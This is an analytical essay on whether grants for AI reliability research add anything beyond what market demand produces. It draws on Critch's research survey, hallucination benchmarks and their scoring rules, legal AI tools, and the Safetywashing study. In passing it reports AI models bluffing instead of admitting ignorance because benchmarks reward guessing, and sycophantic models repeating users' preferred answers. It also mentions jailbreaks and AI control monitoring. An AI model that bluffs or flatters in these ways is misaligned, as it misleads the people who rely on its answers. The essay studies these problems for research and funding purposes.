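# Does funding AI reliability research add anything when customers already pay for reliable AI?

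## The objection that companies would do reliability research anyway

AI reliability research aims to make AI systems work consistently across repeated runs and on inputs unlike their training data, and to make them signal doubt when they are likely to be wrong. Companies that sell AI do a lot of this research themselves, since customers who keep getting wrong answers switch to other providers. Universities and non-profit groups do it too, some with grants from governments and charitable foundations that want to make AI less dangerous. Critics of those grants say they add very little, because the companies would have done the work anyway. Defenders reply that customers pay companies to fix common errors they can see, but pay too little for work that prevents rare disasters or produces knowledge every competitor can copy.

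### The terms of the dispute

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should across repeated runs and varied conditions. A car that starts every morning, in winter and summer, is reliable. Robustness is narrower and refers to how well a system performs when inputs are unusual, have drifted from the training data, or come from an attacker. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave the example of a car that learned to drive on dry roads and then meets rain. A robust car copes with the rain, or at least detects that conditions have changed and pulls over.

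A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

A tail failure is rare but does far more harm than the usual error, as when a toaster burns down the kitchen rather than just burning the bread. Such failures are hard to rule out because there is no obvious end to the rare situations a system may have to handle. In examples from Hendrycks and colleagues, a self-driving car has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, and ignore one on somebody's shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down.

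In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in its price, such as the harm car exhaust does to people living along a road. A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who did not pay, such as street lighting. A published method for training more robust models is a public good, so a company that pays to develop one also benefits its rivals.

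### Critch's case against robustness research

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten fields of AI research on how helpful they are for preventing risks on the scale of human extinction. He also scored how neglected each field was in 2015 and 2020, and forecast a score for 2030. He defined neglect as how far a field's technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary, regardless of how much people discussed the field. He called the scores entirely subjective. Out-of-distribution robustness, the ability to cope with conditions unlike those of training, tied for last place on helpfulness with preference learning, which aims to get AI systems to learn what people want.

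| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Interpretability (seeing how a model reaches its outputs) | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Critch wrote that robustness would never lack attention because "myopic commercial incentives push so strongly in favor of progress on it". Technology companies cannot roll out AI products without it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would release products without thinking about whether they were robust. He expected work that is "both hard and not profitable" to stay neglected. His main example was getting AI systems from different companies and countries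 to cooperate, because no one in particular is responsible for preventing failures there.

In the interview, Critch gave those incentives as his reason for thinking that extra robustness work does nothing special for existential safety. The survey gives two other reasons for the 1/10 for helpfulness. Progress in robustness will mostly help companies put more AI into use more quickly, and people in the field seldom think hard about the structure of society, so they do not see the consequences of what they help to build. Future industry funding alone does not seem to explain the low score, because Critch expected companies to take up interpretability as well, with neglect down to 2/10 by 2030, and still gave it 8/10 for helpfulness. The strongest form of the objection is therefore that companies will fund robustness on their own, and that the main effect of anyone else funding more of it is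 that AI products arrive sooner.

In the comments under the survey, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed the claim about earlier arrival. He wrote that it seemed to assume a developer releases a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. In that case, better research would make the release earlier but the product no more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that developers weigh several qualities together.

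Suppose a developer scores a model on reliability and speed, and releases it when the two scores add up to 12. Without robustness research, the model would be released at 6 and 6. With it, reliability reaches 8 while speed is still at 4, so the developer releases earlier and the public gets a slower but more reliable product. If the developer instead considers only reliability and waits for a 6, the public gets a 6 with or without the research. Critch replied that he was more or less assuming the second case, because reliability dominates real release decisions so strongly that it can be treated as the only factor.

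Neither offered data, but a later account from inside a company fits Christiano's picture better. Rohin Shah, head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that a model such as Gemini has to satisfy about a hundred constraints at once, including safety, following instructions, speed and handling several languages. He said that a change meant to improve one often disturbs others. This is one person's description of one company, but a developer in that position is trading qualities off against each other.

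### Shah's ten percent

Shah, then at Berkeley himself, had also replied to Critch in 2020. He said they might well agree about how strong the incentives were. Citing those incentives, he had estimated a 10% chance of existentially bad failures of intent alignment if longtermists did not intervene. Intent alignment means that an AI system is trying to do what its user wants. Longtermists give great weight to the far future, and many people who work on extinction risk from AI are longtermists. Critch thought that companies would mostly take care of robustness and preference learning, and that governing AI would be much harder. Shah disagreed with that ranking and was a good deal more optimistic about governance.

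Companies can have strong incentives to prevent a catastrophe and still leave a 10% risk of one. Suppose the risk would be 50% (an invented figure) if companies had no reason to care, and their incentives reduce it to 10%. The incentives would then have removed four fifths of the risk. How much the remaining risk matters depends on the size of the loss. For a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives on average. The estimate doesn't show whether anyone knows how to achieve that reduction.

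The 10% figure is also less certain than it looks. It comes from AI Impacts' August 2019 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, in which Shah said his intuition was an 80 to 90% chance that things would go well, then settled on 90%, noting that nobody can predict the future. He was imagining a world in which the AI safety field vanishes but its past work survives and conscientious AI researchers carry on, and he was considering only the danger that AI systems pursue goals of their own against humans. His reasons had little to do with customers. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they failed in fatal ones, and he expected researchers to fix the underlying fault, not just the symptoms. He added that companies would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it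 within a week, he put the chance of doom at perhaps 70%.

*Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) calls Shah's 90% unusually large. Even Shah, whom his interviewers counted as an optimist, left a 10% chance of failure. His figure is evidence against the claim that strong incentives are enough. It is much weaker evidence for robustness grants, because it concerns what AI systems are trying to do, and a system could handle rain, odd road signs and hostile inputs perfectly while pursuing the wrong goal.

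### A formula for counterfactual impact

Counterfactual impact is the difference a piece of work makes compared with what would have happened without it. For a research grant a simple version is:

**counterfactual impact = (additional share of the work × yearly benefit × years by which the result comes sooner) − harm from side effects**

The additional share is the fraction of the funded work that nobody would have been doing at that time without the grant. If half the money pays for experiments that a company had already scheduled, the share is one half. The years are how much sooner the grant produces a result that somebody else might well have found later. The harm includes capabilities externalities, which arise when safety research makes AI systems more capable as a side effect. On Critch's view, it would also include any damage from earlier release.

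Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a result is worth $20 million a year, the additional share is one half, and the research does no harm. If the grant brings the result six months sooner, its impact is ½ × $20 million × ½, or $5 million. If it brings the result eight years sooner, its impact is ½ × $20 million × 8, or $80 million. The impact is sixteen times larger only because the grant saves more time. If the research also had side effects that cost $10 million, the six-month grant would do $5 million of net harm, while the eight-year grant would still do $70 million of net good.

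Critics who say companies "would have done it anyway" need to say how much of the research companies would have done, and when. If an error annoys paying customers every day, outside funding may bring the fix forward by less than six months. For a rare, severe failure, the wait could be long, because there may be no complaints until the accident happens. A fix that removes a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion accident is worth an average of $20 million a year, though in most years its owner would see no benefit.

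The formula treats every year as equal, which is its weakest point. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. If that carries over to AI, a result that arrives while the design is still open is worth more than the same result two years later, when engineers have to add it to an existing design.

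### Three claims inside the objection

The objection that companies would do reliability research anyway combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that companies want reliability, that they will make AI as reliable as society needs, and that outside money changes nothing.

Hardly anyone disputes that companies want reliability. Hendrycks and colleagues, who argue for more safety research, grant that companies have incentives to make systems partly robust. But they argue that these incentives are too weak to prepare systems for rare events outside anyone's past experience, and that competing firms often prioritize low development costs and being first to market over offering the safest product.

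Critch's own arithmetic is evidence against his view that companies will make AI as reliable as society needs. He calculated that to be just 55% sure that a million uses of AI will all avoid some disaster, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each use. A product that failed once in ten thousand uses would satisfy most buyers, but it would fail about a hundred times in a million uses. Critch saw the link to robustness, the problem of knowing that a system is safe for the millionth use when the first thousand went well and the world has changed since, but he counted it toward the field's educational value, which he rated 4/10.

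Externalities, the harms that fall on people outside the transaction, widen the gap. Suppose a fix costs $5 million a year and prevents $20 million a year of damage. Without the fix, the company would lose $3 million in refunds and lost customers, and strangers would bear the other $17 million. A company that counts only its own losses would turn down the fix, even though it prevents four times its cost in damage. Liability law can make the company pay some of the $17 million, but less if the company is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Nisan, a commenter on Critch's survey, made a similar point about alignment, that a product can pass internal review and attract no immediate lawsuits but still not be safe enough.

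Outside money could still make a difference even if companies eventually reached the right level of research, because they might reach it eight years late. But a grant may not fill the shortfall. It may lead other funders to spend less, which economists call crowding out, or it may produce a method that no company gets around to using. Shah's account to Wiblin gives reason to worry about the second possibility. He said that Google DeepMind's safety team has plenty of ideas but too few people to build them into the product, and that the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. He advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic, even though they do care, and to show them exactly what to do and why it won't hurt anything else.

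Outside research can also support regulation. Critch thought computer scientists could help existential safety most by showing in advance that a future rule is technically possible to meet, so that companies could not dismiss it as unrealistic. Shah replied that robustness research does this. If a government demands honest or fair AI systems, engineers need a way to train a system toward that behaviour and a way to make sure the behaviour holds in situations the training did not cover. The second is a robustness problem. If Shah is right, Critch's score of 1/10 for robustness research is too low by Critch's own standard, and the value of the research does not depend on whether customers would have paid for it.

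Outside research has changed what a company does in at least one case. When asked which external research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named Redwood Research's work on AI control, which is about keeping AI systems safe to use even if they turn out to be misaligned. He said the company had always planned to monitor its AI systems, but it took from Redwood a way to judge how well the monitoring works, in particular the distinction between trusted and untrusted models. In the formula, the additional share for this work was above zero but well below one.

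## Hallucinations: an error that customers notice and pay to remove

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. In a typical example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation and got three different answers, all wrong. If customers' spending can fix any reliability problem, it should fix this one, because hallucinations are common, users can often catch them by looking things up, and some users suffer serious consequences from the ones they miss.

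Lawyers have faced the most public penalties for relying on hallucinations. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers had looked for the decisions and could not find them.

Developers behave as if buyers care about accuracy. In May 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model and claimed "significant improvements in factuality across the board", according to The Verge's *OpenAI claims ChatGPT’s new default model hallucinates way less* (2026). In September it advertised its next flagship in *GPT-6 Astra* as handling professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Slogans like these are good evidence that sellers think accuracy attracts customers, though not that the models are accurate.

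OpenAI also turns complaints into tests. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, the company took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error and had the new model answer them. It then checked whether each answer contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Customer complaints can therefore lead very directly to repairs, but only for errors that somebody noticed, since a user who believes a false answer has no reason to flag it.

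### The reversal of April 2025

Customers wanted accurate answers in 2025 too, but that spring OpenAI released two models, o3 and o4-mini, that did worse than the older o1. Both were trained to reason at length before answering. In the system card published that April, OpenAI (2025) compared them with o1 on two tests. SimpleQA has about four thousand factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people.

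| Test | Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI reported the "right" and "hallucinated" columns. The last column is the remainder, assuming both are shares of all questions, as the totals suggest. On that assumption, o3 left 8% of PersonQA questions unanswered, compared with 37% for o1. For every hundred questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones.

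OpenAI gave much the same explanation, that o3 makes more claims overall and so gets more right and more wrong. It attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models know less about the world, and said the cause of the pattern needed more research. It did not say whether the models could search the web during these tests, but scores below 50% on SimpleQA suggest that they could not.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the headlines suggested. PersonQA is OpenAI's own test, and as far as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) could tell, the company had shared no further details of it. He doubted that the result deserved dozens of news stories. On SimpleQA, which outsiders can run, o3's hallucination rate was only seven percentage points higher than o1's.

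Less than five months later, OpenAI had a small model that guessed much less. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer model's error rate was 49 points lower because it declined questions that o4-mini would have guessed at, not because it got more right. An outside grant aimed at this fault could have brought the fix forward by a few months at most.

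### Why tests reward guessing

If a model can learn to say "I don't know", it is odd that developers didn't teach this much earlier. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation, based on how models first learn and how developers grade them.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and in doing so assigns a probability to every possible statement. We could use those probabilities to sort statements into true and false by counting everything above a cutoff as true. Kalai and colleagues prove that if this sorting is often wrong, the model must also produce false statements, at roughly twice the sorting's error rate or more. The proof assumes that the model is well calibrated in a weak sense, which this first stage of training tends to ensure.

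Sorting works well where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but birthdays have no pattern. If the model never saw a person's birthday, nothing in the text helps it tell the one right date from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions, even if everything in the training text is true.

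But that result covers only the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further, partly to stop it from stating falsehoods. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so guessing can never lower the score. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that admits ignorance has none. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Since developers choose training methods and models by such scores, they end up selecting for bluffing, even if nobody at the company wants it.

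Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect

**p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3**

points from answering. At 60% confidence that is −0.6, so it should decline. At 90% it is +0.6, so it should answer. The break-even point is 75%. More generally, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only above confidence *t*, so a penalty of 1 sets the bar at 50% and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip. Its own formula gives 3.)

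None of this was new. Some national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, took marks off for wrong answers, and in 1970 engineers were analysing when a machine should decline to answer. The hard part is getting the people who run the main leaderboards to change their scoring. As long as those leaderboards grade on accuracy, a developer that trains for honesty will look worse than its rivals.

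Customers can also push developers away from accuracy, because they want pleasing answers as well as true ones. Companies train models on human ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A user sees an unhelpful "I don't know" immediately, but may not discover that an answer is wrong until a week later, if ever.

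### What a cheap fix does to the scores

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows how this could keep a fix off the market. The researchers asked each of four leading models 4,326 SimpleQA questions on default settings. They then added a simple check in which the model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed.

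| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The error columns are calculated from the published scores by subtracting each model's score under a one-point penalty from its accuracy. The check cut errors by about two thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude. It also lowered accuracy in all four, so a company that adopted it would have dropped on any leaderboard that counts only right answers. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, the check raised every model's score at every penalty they tried. Telling the models about the penalty helped even without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 points per hundred questions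 at a one-point penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores give a company a reason to turn down such a fix. It includes no case of a company doing so, although three of its four authors did the work at OpenAI and would be well placed to know of one. Companies also have a legitimate commercial reason to hesitate. A customer who already checks every answer loses between 3 and 13 right answers per hundred because of the fix, and the company has to run the model three times instead of once.

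### Scores once errors cost points

The market for AI ratings adopted error penalties quickly. In November 2025, ten weeks after the first Kalai preprint, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. It gives one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for declining to answer. It is unclear whether the preprint influenced the test, and ten weeks is a short time to build a test with about six thousand questions.

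Its headline "hallucination rate" counts only the questions a model failed to get right, and is the share of those it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model had the highest accuracy yet on the test, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, as the blog Live in the Future reported. Of every hundred questions, it answered about 37 wrongly and left about 6 unanswered or partly answered, so the 86% refers to 37 of the 43 questions it failed to get right, not to all its answers.

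Buyers could see the difference between products. The newsletter writer karozieminski, in *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, listed hallucination rates of 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and advised readers to use Claude for facts and GPT-5.5 for code. The market was partly working as the objection predicts. But OpenAI could lose the customers who needed citations and still keep those who wanted code, so it had less reason to fix the problem than a single ranking of models would suggest.

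GPT-5.5's net score is about 20 (57 minus 37). By September GPT-6 Astra led the same leaderboard with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the new version can't be compared with older ones. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, at 68%, with a net score of 46. These figures allow a rough estimate of how many questions in a hundred each model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines, and of how the models would rank if errors were penalized more or less heavily.

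| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly answered | 36 | 10 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 59 | 68 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 54 | 46 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | 44 | 2 |

Claude is the better choice for someone who loses nothing from a wrong answer, and Gemini is far better for someone who loses three times what a right answer is worth. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It is not among the top three on net score, so it got at most about 48% of the questions right. Much of its low hallucination rate must come from declining to answer.

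Error rates look far lower on everyday requests with search switched on. The news site Aigazine reported OpenAI's own results on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with an AI model grading the responses. GPT-5 made at least one major error in 7.3% of responses. The figure rose to 8.8% with GPT-5.1, a second, smaller reversal, then fell to 5.8% with GPT-5.2. Without browsing, GPT-5.2's rate was 10.9%. Search supplies facts the model lacks, but the model is still rewarded for guessing when the search fails. OpenAI reported progress on this in September 2026. It gave models tasks that normally need a search but disabled the search tool, and Astra failed to admit the problem a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

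No single test has been used on models from o1 through those of October 2026, so nobody can measure the overall progress with one number. Within each series, the later models are mostly better, though there were setbacks that lasted months.

### Legal research tools

Law firms should be ideal customers for AI that doesn't hallucinate. They have money, checking citations is part of their work, and a judge may fine them for a false one. By 2024 LexisNexis was advertising "hallucination-free" linked legal citations in its AI research tool, and its competitor Thomson Reuters was selling tools that drew their answers from its own legal databases.

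Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study first released in 2024, by asking both companies' tools more than 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general model, so connecting a model to a legal database helped a good deal. But they still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

Part of the gap comes from what each side counted. LexisNexis's promise covered linked citations, but a link can lead to a real court decision that does not support the sentence it follows. The Stanford researchers counted that as a hallucination, along with plain errors of law. It may be worse for a lawyer than an invented case, because a search exposes an invented case in a minute, while a lawyer has to read a real case to find out that it says something else. Sellers had removed invented cases, which customers catch most easily,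 but left much of the error that takes work to find.

The products have changed since 2024, so those percentages should not be applied to current versions. The industry's own testing has changed too. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, worked with Artificial Analysis on a benchmark of 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Graders compare each finished document with its sources, and a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. That penalty is much harsher than 3 points, and a seller helped set it. Buyers in the legal market bear the cost of errors themselves, and commercial demand there eventually produced a strict test, although a university made the first independent measurement.

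### Demand, capability and research

General capability explains part of the progress in reducing hallucinations. More capable models can answer more questions correctly, which leaves fewer questions for which they might make up an answer, and scores on some truthfulness tests, such as TruthfulQA, rise with capability. But o3 was more accurate than o1 and still hallucinated more, and GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record while giving wrong answers, instead of declining, to most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Hallucinations fell sharply from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini even though accuracy also fell slightly, so greater knowledge can't explain that drop. Something in the training must have made the newer model more likely to decline to answer.

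Published research had shown how to do that. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) describes training models with rewards of different sizes for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The experimenters could change the reward while keeping the model's size fixed, so their results are better evidence about causes than any comparison of commercial releases. The experiment doesn't establish whether OpenAI or Google used that method, or how much it contributed.

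Published research isn't necessarily paid for by outsiders, either. Kalai and Nachum, two of the four people who wrote the follow-up to the 2025 Kalai preprint, still listed OpenAI as their employer in 2026. The US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation's investigator programme supported the preprint work of Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, the one academic on both papers. Grant money therefore contributed to the best-known argument about why hallucinations persist, but it is impossible to know whether OpenAI's researchers would have reached it without him.

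Commercial demand probably had the largest effect on how soon fixes reached users. It gave OpenAI a reason to collect flagged errors, and gave Artificial Analysis and Harvey a reason to build stricter tests. But we can't measure how much of the improvement it caused compared with the other two causes. Developers release larger models, better search and new training methods together, and seldom publish how much each contributed. The causes also depend on each other. If a published method halves errors, but a company adopts it only because customers complain, the improvement required both the method and the complaints, so all of it could be credited to either one.

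The objection to outside funding is largely right for everyday hallucinations. Companies were already working on them, and they corrected the most visible setback within months. A grant for another general method of making chatbots more accurate would probably add little. There is a better case for funding work that measures errors buyers cannot easily see. The Stanford group did this for real citations attached to the wrong claims. A seller has little reason to be the first to publish how often such errors occur, and customers can't demand a fix until somebody has shown them the problem.

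## Safety benchmarks: which scores rise with general capability

More capable models tend to score higher on most tests, including many meant to measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. General capability is the common factor behind a model's scores on many tests of knowledge and reasoning. If a company trains a larger model that also scores higher on a truthfulness test, it can advertise progress on safety without having done any safety research.

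Companies already spend heavily on capability, so a safety score that rises with capability will probably keep rising even if no grants fund work on it.

### How the study measured capability

Ren and colleagues first ran 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks covering mathematics, medical exams, common sense and similar subjects. The smallest model had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

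A score of 60% can be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another, so they rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If *B* is a model's rescaled result on a benchmark and *w* is the weight of that benchmark, then

**capability score = B₁w₁ + B₂w₂ + … + B₁₂w₁₂**

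where the squares of the weights add up to 1. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, because a model that does well in medicine usually does well in mathematics too. Mixtral 8x22B, a large French model, scored 4.85. The smallest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, scored −7.56.

The last step was to compare the capability score with each safety score. The capabilities correlation is the rank correlation between the two across models. With *n* models, no ties, and *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

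**ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))**

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which Ren and colleagues write as 80%. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low.

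### Which scores rose and which fell

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognises unaltered photographs that image models find hard | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Handles reading questions written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
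| RMS calibration error | States confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Withstands prompts meant to unlock harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Gradient attacks on images | Recognises images that an attacker has slightly altered | −41.8% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Weapons-related knowledge | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

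Ren and colleagues reversed scores where necessary so that higher always means safer. For jailbreaks they counted failed attacks instead of successful ones, and on the weapons test a model loses safety points for each question it answers correctly. A positive correlation therefore means that more capable models did better on safety, and a negative one that they did worse. The figures for weapons knowledge are unsurprising, since a model that knows more in general also knows more about pathogens.

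Three rows use a different measure of capability. The image rows compare 63 models trained to resist attacks, using accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The calibration row gives the correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For the other four tests at the top of the table, Ren and colleagues also calculated correlations with the computing power used in training, which were within five points of the figures shown.

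The results partly support Critch's view that companies will work on out-of-distribution robustness and preference learning themselves. ImageNet-A and MT-Bench, the tests closest to those two fields, both correlate strongly with capability. On AdvGLUE, which adds typos and swapped words to ordinary language questions, the correlation was 65.5%, about the same as the 61.7% for the unaltered questions. But resistance to jailbreaks was negatively correlated with capability.

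Ren and colleagues suggest that models outgrow a fixed set of hard examples more easily than an attack that adapts to them. ANLI and ImageNet-A may have measured something separate from general capability in older models, but they no longer do. This can't be the whole explanation, because the human-written jailbreaks are also a fixed set.

Even within one benchmark, two sets of questions can correlate differently with general capability. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short scenes. The correlation is −37.3% when the scene leaves the answer open and 76.8% when the scene contains the answer, since the model then mostly has to read carefully. BBQ includes the second kind of question only as a contrast to the first, but Google DeepMind reported the score on it as a safety result for its Gemma models.

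### Why two calibration measures disagree

The table gives 20.1% for calibration. With the Brier score, another common measure, the figure would have been 95.5%.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RMS calibration error compares the confidence with the share of answers that are right at that confidence, then takes the root of the average squared difference. For both, lower is better. Take all the answers a model gives with confidence *c*, and let *p* be the share of them that are right. Their average squared gap is

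**p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)**

The first term on the right is the calibration term, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The second is the refinement term, which does not depend on stated confidence. It is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all of them are.

Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration term is 0 and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4, so its Brier score is 0.24. A second model assigns 99% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration term is 0.008 and its refinement term is 0.09, so its Brier score is about 0.10. The second model gets the better score even though it is overconfident by nine points and the first is perfectly calibrated.

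A ranking of different models by Brier score is therefore mostly a ranking by accuracy, and a developer could present a higher rank as progress on calibration. The score works well for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, because accuracy then stays about the same.

RMS calibration error does not measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

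Ren and colleagues also found that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which have not yet been trained for conversation. Chat training made the models' confidence a less accurate guide to whether their answers were right, so a company can make a model less reliable in one way while improving what customers notice.

### The case for moving research elsewhere

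Ren and colleagues base their advice to researchers on the "Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that clever methods designed for a fixed amount of computing power keep being outperformed by methods that make good use of more. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on faults that will persist or get worse in larger models, rather than those that will disappear anyway. If a test measures a safety property accurately and its scores rise with capability, the property will probably improve in future models even if today's do badly. Their advice applies safety-capabilities balance, the criterion that research should improve safety relative to general capability.

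They also warn funders that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when applying for grants. They don't think greater capability makes AI safer overall, because the progress that makes models more truthful also makes them more useful to someone planning an attack.

The advice is more testable than a general appeal to market incentives, but a correlation isn't enough to support it, partly because the cause is unclear. Larger models tend to come from richer companies, which may also do more safety work, and that work could be raising the safety scores. Base models offer a partial check because much safety training comes later. TruthfulQA still has a 69.7% correlation with capability among base models. Most of the relationship therefore seems to exist before the later training, though richer companies may also have used cleaner data.

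Safety research can itself produce a high correlation between a safety score and general capability. Ren and colleagues say that a good safety technique should make models safer as they scale. If a university group invents such a technique and every company adopts it, the safety score will rise with each generation of models, and an observer might conclude that the problem would have been solved without safety research. The correlation would be a reason not to fund another grant on that problem, but it wouldn't show that the original grant was unnecessary.

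A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much scores improve. If five models, ordered from least to most capable, block 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of attacks, the correlation is 100%, but the best model still lets 95% of attacks through. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this by also looking at how steeply scores rise.

Benchmarks have a bigger gap in detecting rare, severe failures. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers would probably not appear. Even a perfect score would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 270. In an invented example, an ordinary error costs $1 and occurs in 4% of answers, while a disastrous one costs $100,000 and occurs once in 10,000 answers. The average cost per answer is $10.04. If the next model halves the ordinary errors, its test score rises but the average cost falls only to $10.02.

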